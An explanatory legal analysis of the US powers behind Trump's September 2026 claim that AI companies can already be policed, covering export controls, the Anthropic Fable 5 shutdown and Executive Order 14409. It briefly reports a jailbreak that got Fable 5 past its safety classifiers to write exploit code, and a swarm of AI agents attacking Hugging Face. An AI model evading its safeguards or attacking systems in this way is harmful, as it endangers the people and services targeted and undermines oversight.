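# The US legal powers behind Trump's September 2026 claim that AI companies can already be policed

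## What did Trump say on September 14, 2026, and which laws did he name?

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development and more government oversight. President Donald Trump replied that the country needed no new rules. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on September 14 on Truth Social, his social media platform. The United States has no general federal statute on how companies may develop artificial intelligence. When the federal government acts against an AI company, it relies on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as controlling exports, prosecuting fraud or supplying the military.

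Trump named no statute or agency. His only example was a claim that his administration had stopped Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from doing bad or potentially bad things, but he did not say what those things were. Any list of the laws he had in mind is therefore a judgment about which existing laws could fit his words.

### The appeal that Trump was answering

The argument began inside the AI industry on September 8, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposed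 improving models more slowly, though not halting, so that alignment work and verification could catch up. MercoPress' *Trump rejects calls to regulate AI and targets Anthropic's CEO* (2026) lists the essay's three steps: outside evaluators inside the companies, common standards among democratic countries, and eventually global coordination that includes China.

Amodei gave two reasons for the timing, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report. AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal within hours. Altman said the companies would need Washington's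 help with "international coordination". A power to prosecute or regulate American companies would not provide that.

Some people doubted the companies' motives. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that fear of product liability claims had motivated the appeal. He also thought China was unlikely to join any global agreement.

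### The posts, in order

Monday morning's post was Trump's third rejection of the appeal in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). Raw Story's *'Traitors beware'* (2026) reproduces most of it. Trump wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. He said his administration had "stopped AI 'people' from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things,' like Dario (Anthropic!)", who was now posing as a "perfect little angel", and would continue to do so. He then wrote the sentence about criminal and regulatory power, complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that he said only China welcomed, and warned: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!"

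Trump published a second long post that afternoon, according to the updated Axios text reposted in *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI* (Corky, 2026). In the post, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax, and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone, Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

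Trump's morning post has less legal substance than its capitalized words suggest. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters report, took the remark about Amodei to mean that the government had already used its safety tools on him. That is a reasonable reading, but Trump wrote only that his administration had "stopped" people. As background, the Associated Press cited the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a security risk and the government's temporary ban of one of the company's more advanced models. Trump may have meant one or both of these episodes, or something that never became public. Neither episode was a criminal case, so on the available readings his only example does not support the word "CRIMINAL".

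Trump came closest to naming an offense with the word "Treasonists", in a warning that Scribner took to be aimed at AI's critics. The Constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or siding with its enemies and giving them aid and comfort. Asking for slower AI development clearly doesn't meet either definition.

There is also some tension between the two posts. In the morning Trump was proud of the government's power to regulate AI companies, but by the afternoon he was warning that strong regulation could bankrupt them. The most charitable interpretation seems to be that the morning post was about powers the government holds but mostly chooses not to use. That would make the posts consistent, but it leaves open which powers those are.

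### Did anyone say later which powers he meant?

Trump apparently named no laws, and in the reporting on his posts and his remarks over the following weeks, neither the White House nor any official links the claim to a statute. Vice President JD Vance spoke on the same day and, like Trump, asked why AI companies wanted the government to regulate them. But Vance also called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). That call fits poorly with the idea that existing law is enough, although someone can believe the government has strong powers and still want clearer ones. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, expected Trump to call in the companies' leaders to talk about corporate responsibility. Raw Story mentions reports that Trump's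 aides had pressed for a prime-time address to announce some regulation.

Trump had a good opportunity to fill in the claim on September 29, when he met AI executives at the White House and announced an accord with them. A reporter asked who should answer for it when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. "It's not AI, it's SI," Trump replied, adding that he had officially renamed the technology "Super Intelligence". Another reporter asked whether the accord was binding, and Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding, yeah," according to Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026). The accord provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). James (2026) reported in *Trump Swats Down AI Regulation, Urges 'Tremendous Self-Policing' Among 'Super Intelligence'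 Companies* that Trump was now counting on the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and considering a ten-member board to oversee the industry. Two weeks earlier, he had called the government's power tremendous. He abruptly ended a session with the press when a reporter began to challenge the "hoax" position, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Trump Handlers Cut Event*.

The government may have legal power over AI companies even if it uses a voluntary accord, because officials often prefer a promise to a lawsuit, and companies promise more readily when they think the alternative is worse. Still, if anyone in the administration had specific statutes in mind, a question about an AI agent's crime was an obvious moment to name one.

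Trump's tone softened in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the US far behind China ("Trump says AI risks can be managed...", Reuters, November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" ("Trump warns against robust regulations...", Bloomberg, November 2026).

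By saying he doesn't mind guardrails, Trump gave up the line that the president is the only guardrail AI needs. But he neither retracted nor added detail to his September 14 claim about existing law, and by November 19 he was again arguing against strong new rules. The Congress elected in November has an appetite for AI legislation, but any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who still favors a light touch, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Until a bill does, the federal government has to rely on the laws it already has, which makes them more important.

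### Where a president's power over a company comes from

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house passes over a veto. A regulation is a rule that a federal agency writes under authority from a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Companies have to obey a valid regulation just as they have to obey a statute.

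An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It directs how agencies use the powers they have, but it cannot give them powers that Congress withheld. A president can also easily revoke one, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI oversight after returning to office in 2025. He issued a fuller order of his own more than 16 months later, in June 2026.

A social media post ranks below all of these and binds no company. Trump has blurred the difference between a post and a law before. In January 2026 he demanded in a post that credit card companies cap their interest rates. Two days later, a reporter asked what would happen to companies that did not comply by January 20. Trump said they would be "in violation of the law", although no such law existed. Asked whether Congress had passed one, he answered, "No, I want a cap." The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump,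 79, Confuses His Truth Social Rant With the Law* recounts the exchange.

The principle that a president's orders need a legal basis is old, and the Supreme Court stated it most famously in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman had ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The mill owners sued, and the Court ruled for them. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Truman's power to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and the Court found it in neither. The Constitution gives presidents some powers directly, including command of the armed forces and the pardon, but it gives the power to regulate commerce to Congress.

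Judges today rely mostly on a separate opinion in the same case, by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided. When Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain and depends on the circumstances. Much of AI policy falls into this middle category because most of the relevant statutes are older than the technology.

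Congress usually gives the government power over companies in one of a few forms. In a criminal prosecution, the Justice Department charges a person or company with an offense, and a conviction can bring fines or, for people, prison. Only Congress can create a federal crime, and it cannot do so retroactively. In civil enforcement, an agency asks a court or its own administrative judges for money or an order to stop, and nobody goes to prison. Under licensing, Congress forbids an activity unless an agency has given permission, as it does with selling a new drug or running a nuclear reactor. No federal statute requires a license to release AI models in general, though the Commerce Department can require licenses for exports.

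The government is also a very large customer, and it can refuse to buy from AI companies. Lawyers would not usually call that regulation, but Trump might. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic falls mostly into this category.

### Five questions to ask of any power

"Tremendous" is not a legal measure, so a power's usefulness against an AI company is better judged by who can use it, what conduct it covers, whether it works before or after harm, what proof it requires, and how far a court can review it.

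Trump wrote "we", so it matters who can use a given law. "We" includes federal prosecutors and the Commerce Department, but not state attorneys general or customers who sue over an injury. Lawsuits by states and customers may do a lot to police AI companies, and Sacks evidently thought the companies feared them. But they cannot count as evidence for Trump's claim, because a president does not control them.

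The older statutes mostly cover specific acts, such as breaking into a computer, deceiving investors or sending restricted technology abroad. None of them makes it an offense to build a more capable model than last year's. Amodei complained about the overall pace of development, and a government could enforce every fraud and hacking law perfectly without affecting that pace much.

Timing is probably the most important question. Criminal law mainly applies after harm is done. It can deter people, and prosecutors can charge an attempt or a conspiracy before anyone gets hurt, but only once somebody has taken a step toward a crime. Trump, however, spoke of stopping someone from doing "potentially bad" things. That is prevention, which usually requires licenses or orders that take effect at once. Punishment afterward may be enough if the harm is small or reversible. But a prosecution two years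 later would do little to make up for the kind of event Amodei described, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or more.

The powers that sound most severe are not the easiest to use, because the proof officials need varies widely. To convict a company, prosecutors must persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes they must also prove mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove when an AI agent committed the act and no employee ordered it. In a civil case the government normally has to show only that its version is more likely true than not. A licensing agency may need to prove very little, because the applicant has to make the case for permission. For some national security powers, a finding by a senior official is enough to start.

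Finally, judges can set aside an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 if it goes beyond the statute or is arbitrary. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, they also decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, which makes it riskier to stretch an old law to cover a new technology. But Congress has exempted some powers from much of this review, and review takes time even where it is available. An order can keep a product off the market for weeks before a judge rules on it. A company that needs the government's contracts or goodwill may comply and negotiate, in which case no judge rules on whether the order was lawful.

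## How did the Commerce Department use export controls to take two AI models offline?

As background to Trump's boast about stopping Amodei, the Associated Press mentioned a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. The order covered two models and came from the Commerce Department, which can require companies to get a license before they send sensitive goods, software or technology to foreigners. These rules are called export controls, and in AI they had been used mostly to keep advanced chips out of China. In June 2026 Commerce applied them to AI models for the first time, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer within hours. This episode probably fits Trump's phrase about stopping "potentially bad" things best.

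### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5, which was released to the public, had much stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous.

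At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without a published rule. Anthropic needed a license before it could give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. That last category included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter would stay in force until Commerce sent another one.

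The export controls still allowed American citizens and permanent residents to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled the models for everyone. The worldwide shutdown therefore resulted partly from how Anthropic signs up its customers. A company that had already verified their citizenship could have kept serving Americans.

The shutdown also hurt people the US government presumably wanted to help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to both models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive research, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

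### What prompted the letter

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The government and Anthropic agree that the jailbreak existed but disagree about how much it mattered.

David Sacks gave the government's version of events, recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" work, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On this account, the government reluctantly used the export order as a last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

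Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence and said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

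Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler answered, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

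The government hasn't published that evaluation, so Anthropic's account is the more detailed one, but Anthropic was defending its own product. Even if it is right about these particular flaws, officials could reasonably have worried that a similar trick would later unlock something worse. But Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards whose weakness had led another part to act.

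### How the models came back

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 as they were. The same day, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

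Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Baran reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

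No statute requires AI companies to make such promises. Commerce obtained them because it held something Anthropic needed back, and other companies noticed. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't join the voluntary testing arrangement that Trump's June executive order created.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

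The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes Commerce to control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations. For most controls, the Bureau publishes a list that describes each item and the destinations for which it needs a license, and exporters look up their product. Lutnick instead relied on two narrower provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes.

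One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Congress said that one way to impose such a control is to tell a single company that it needs a license, which helps the government's case. But the provision covers technologies that officials have identified through a process set out earlier in the same section, which involves several agencies and a public comment period. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

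Kessler's testimony suggests that it hadn't. He said that the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, because is-informed letters don't require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications do. That may be how the Bureau usually sends such letters, but it is harder to reconcile with a provision that depends on several agencies having first identified the technology.

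Lutnick's other ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets the Bureau require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will support or reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The regulation applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela but not Canada or Britain. The letter nevertheless applied to every Canadian and Briton who was not also an American citizen or permanent resident.

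Commerce could answer that access to an online model is easy to pass along. A Chinese intelligence officer could pose as a customer in Toronto, and a license requirement limited to China would do little to stop that. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but called a worldwide requirement on this ground "without precedent". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly regularly before, but for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Those letters often came shortly before a public rule.

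Commerce could have taken a more orthodox route by using 0Y521, a temporary category in the regulations for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent listing. Mayer Brown suggested that the Bureau could use the category to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer. That would take more work than a letter, and officials would have to explain why Fable 5 met the thresholds and GPT-5.5 did not.

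### Is a model's reply an export?

Both provisions apply only if something is exported, reexported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. The main legal dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when, for example, an engineer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5 and receives an answer but no copy of the model.

Under the 2018 act, an export includes sending an item out of the country in any manner. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. Letting an engineer in Toronto use a model might therefore count as sending an item abroad, and letting a Canadian engineer use it in Chicago might count as a release. Both depend on whether Commerce is controlling the model's weights, the text it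 produces, or the ability to use it at all.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to weights, since they are the technology itself. Anthropic would clearly be exporting them if it emailed them to Toronto. But Fable 5's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and customers never receive them. A license requirement for weights alone would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company needs to fix the safeguards.

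In the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, for the first time, for the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both treat the rule as gone by June 2026, but the formal rescission came only on November 19, 2026. It removed the entry for model weights, 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained a control on weights, even though the administration had said it would rescind it. He didn't use that control, which wouldn't have applied to ordinary users anyway.

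The government has a better argument about the model's outputs. The act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and it makes no difference whether an engineer or a machine wrote that information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law already clearly covers some AI outputs. In tests it describes, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. For at least one category of military equipment, every model produced information that would likely need a license under the State Department's separate rules for weapons. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, so the tests are a proof of concept.

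The same article identifies the developer as the likely exporter. The foreign user is the recipient, and the developer decides what safeguards to install and who gets access.

On this theory, Anthropic would export something each time Fable 5 gave a foreigner the information needed for a controlled hacking tool. Commerce has controlled some such tools since 2022, with an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities so that others can fix them. But most answers people seek from a model, such as help with French grammar, would not be exports. To justify banning all foreign use, the government has to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block dangerous outputs, so the dispute over the jailbreak matters legally as well as politically. Lutnick's letter also fits the theory badly, because he required a license for the two models by name and did not identify any controlled item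 that their outputs would help someone make.

Lutnick's broadest claim was that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export. The Bureau had taken nearly the opposite position for 17 years, in three advisory opinions that Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes. In 2009 it concluded that a company renting out computing power isn't the exporter of the data customers create with it. In 2011 it added that such a company doesn't need deemed-export licenses for foreign technicians who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it concluded that letting people use software online, without downloading it, is not an export of the software.

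The 2014 opinion is the closest to Anthropic's situation, and it is bad for the government. The 2009 opinion is less damaging than it first appears, because it concerned customers who did their own work on rented machines, whereas with Fable 5 the company's system supplies the content. All three opinions addressed particular facts, and none dealt with a program that can write an exploit. The government still has room to argue that the model's outputs are exports, but very little room to argue that access alone is an export.

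*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, makes the fullest case against Commerce. It cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

The essay then compares the model with ordinary software. Programmers write and read source code, while computers run object code. Giving a foreigner in the United States the object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The essay argues that if that possibility doesn't count as a release, the possibility of learning about a model from its answers shouldn't either. The comparison is strong for the Canadian in Chicago, who gets even less than object code, but weaker for the engineer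 in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. In that case, Anthropic has to rely on the simpler point that the program never left.

Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This copies some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. Repeated access can therefore leak the technology in a way that viewing a web page does not, and the object-code comparison may understate this risk, because distillation at scale is practical. But distillation requires systematic querying, so a lawyer who asks ten questions about a contract does not cause a release of the model. The letter was also reportedly prompted by a concern about hacking, not distillation.

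### What Congress has and hasn't done

The House voted 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 for a bill that would settle the point for the future. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce require licenses when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from another location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centers, but the wording is broad enough to cover AI models.

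The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. On June 25, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it, and the bill has apparently not advanced since. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

Critics of the letter treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks the power today. Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, had said that under current law the Bureau "has no authority to require a license" for remote access to chips. This is embarrassing for the government, but a judge wouldn't have to give it much weight. Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, and one chamber's vote on an unfinished bill is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018.

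The Bureau's later conduct is mixed evidence on whether using a model online is an export. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued that November, requires a company to get a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will supply a large amount of computing power to certain firms, including Chinese-owned ones. Data centers already supplying such firms must get a license within 90 days to continue, or face future export restrictions. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the Bureau's old position on hosted software without entirely overturning it. By requiring a license to continue an existing service, the Bureau regulated more than shipments without waiting for Congress. But the rule concerns computing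 power from advanced chips, not the use of models, so it doesn't settle the question.

### "Plausible", or a stretch?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal authority for the order "plausible". The Harvard Law Review essay called it "novel and uncertain" and the release theory "a considerable stretch". But Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, so the two assessments are closer than they sound. His "plausible" was partly a comparison with the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which he considered legally dubious.

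Timing explains much of the remaining difference. Rozenshtein published on June 15, one day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to work out the best argument Commerce might make, and he settled on one about dangerous outputs. The Harvard essay could examine the argument Lutnick actually made. It found that the letter applied a military-intelligence rule for a handful of countries to the whole world and named no controlled item. The essay is more convincing about this letter, but Rozenshtein may well be right about a more careful one, limited to certain cyber capabilities and backed by published findings.

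### Penalties, and how little a court can review

Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Under 50 U.S.C. 4819, willfully violating the export rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Even if a violation isn't willful, Commerce can bar a company from exporting and impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted upward for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Commerce counted each foreign user as a separate violation, 10,000 users would expose a company to $3 billion in civil penalties before the inflation adjustment.

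Trump's word "CRIMINAL" therefore has some basis in export law, although nobody charged Anthropic with anything. Willfulness is usually hard to prove against a company, but an is-informed letter makes it easier, because a company that keeps a model online after the Commerce Secretary has told it to get a license can hardly claim ignorance. The company could still argue that it broke no rule because remote access isn't an export, but its executives would have to risk prison to test that argument.

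The safer course is to sue first, but Congress has made that difficult. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, Commerce's work under the act is exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections that let courts strike down arbitrary decisions. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, or argue that officials went entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington heard a claim of the second kind from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The judges required the company to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command in the statute, and refused to suspend the listing. Three years later, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, the Supreme Court said such claims rarely succeed, comparing them to a Hail Mary pass.

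This also limits how much *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling against deference to agencies, can help a company. The ruling rests on the Administrative Procedure Act's instructions to courts, and Congress exempted export controls from those instructions. A judge might therefore think that Commerce has misread the word "export" but still let the order stand because the mistake isn't obvious enough.

*Loper Bright* would matter less in a criminal case, because courts already don't defer to prosecutors about what a criminal statute means. But Commerce defined "release" in its own regulations, and under *Kisor v. Wilkie*, a 2019 decision that *Loper Bright* did not overturn, judges may still defer to an agency's reading of its own unclear rule. They shouldn't do so when the reading is new and takes people by surprise, and software companies had relied on the Bureau's advisory opinions since 2009.

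### Why no judge ruled on the letter

Anthropic never challenged the order in court. It complied, negotiated, and said it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. But one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for attorneys. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada. It asked the judge to set the order aside and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

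Commerce restored access a week later. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". But federal courts decide only live disputes, and Legion had its tools back. It might have argued that the government could easily do it again, since Lutnick had reserved the right to, but that would have meant paying for a long and uncertain fight over an order that no longer affected it.

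The government has used its strongest preventive power over an AI model without a court deciding whether that power exists, and this could easily happen again.

### Who and what the power cannot reach

Export law applies only when there is a foreign recipient. Commerce cannot use it to stop an American company from training a dangerous model, running it internally with American staff, or selling it to American citizens in the United States. It also doesn't cover a domestic criminal who uses a jailbreak. The June order affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. If developers respond by verifying nationality, the next letter will cut off their foreign customers but not their domestic ones, which would make the threat less powerful.

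Export controls could affect AI development mainly by restricting foreign employees, who make up a substantial share of the technical workforce at American AI companies. A license requirement for weights or internal models could keep them from their work, which might slow a laboratory down considerably. But it would exclude staff by nationality, including safety researchers, so it is poorly suited to making models safer. Lutnick seems to have accepted this by June 26, when he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5.

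Another gap is the exclusion for published material, which covers technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it along. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic had a plausible claim to this exclusion. But the claim looks weak for Fable 5, because the millions of people who could use the model couldn't obtain a copy of it. A reply to one customer isn't a publication either.

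Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, fit the exclusion much better. Even the AI Diffusion Rule controlled only closed weights, as the full title of Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* indicates. Commerce could try to narrow the exclusion, which is in its own regulations, or send a developer a letter before it publishes. Either step would probably bring a free-speech challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Model weights differ from source code, so the government might win. But a license requirement imposed after publication would have little effect, because it cannot recall files that people around the world have already copied.

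The power is therefore greater over models that a developer can still monitor, repair and withdraw than over models that nobody can recall. It also covers only American technology. While Fable 5 was offline, Commerce's letter did not restrict Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities.

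## Can the government require a safety check before a model is released?

No federal statute requires developers to submit a model for a safety check before release, and apart from the export rules and perhaps some emergency powers, no agency has an obvious way to require one. Without such a check, the government may act only after people have had a chance to abuse a model, as when Commerce cut off Fable 5 three days after its release. Trump instead created a voluntary process on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, and six companies signed an accord with him in September. But in late June the government got OpenAI to hold back a release, so the process may not be entirely voluntary.

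### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409 followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. That draft asked developers to volunteer their models for review 90 days before release. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that the final order cut this to 30 days.

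Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. It gave three agencies 60 days to build classified tests of how well a model can hack. The agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks. The NSA's director decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify whose staff will test a particular model. The Commerce Department, whose own testing body had experience with Anthropic's safeguards, has only a consulting role.

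The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had entered the development process before models reach the public.

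The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government one week would still be within the order's terms.

This is limited as a safety check in two ways. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers might never be covered. A model also cannot fail the tests, because the threshold only determines which models the government sees early. Officials gain no power to stop a release if the results are alarming.

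Trump also specified in Section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### A finished framework that the public cannot read

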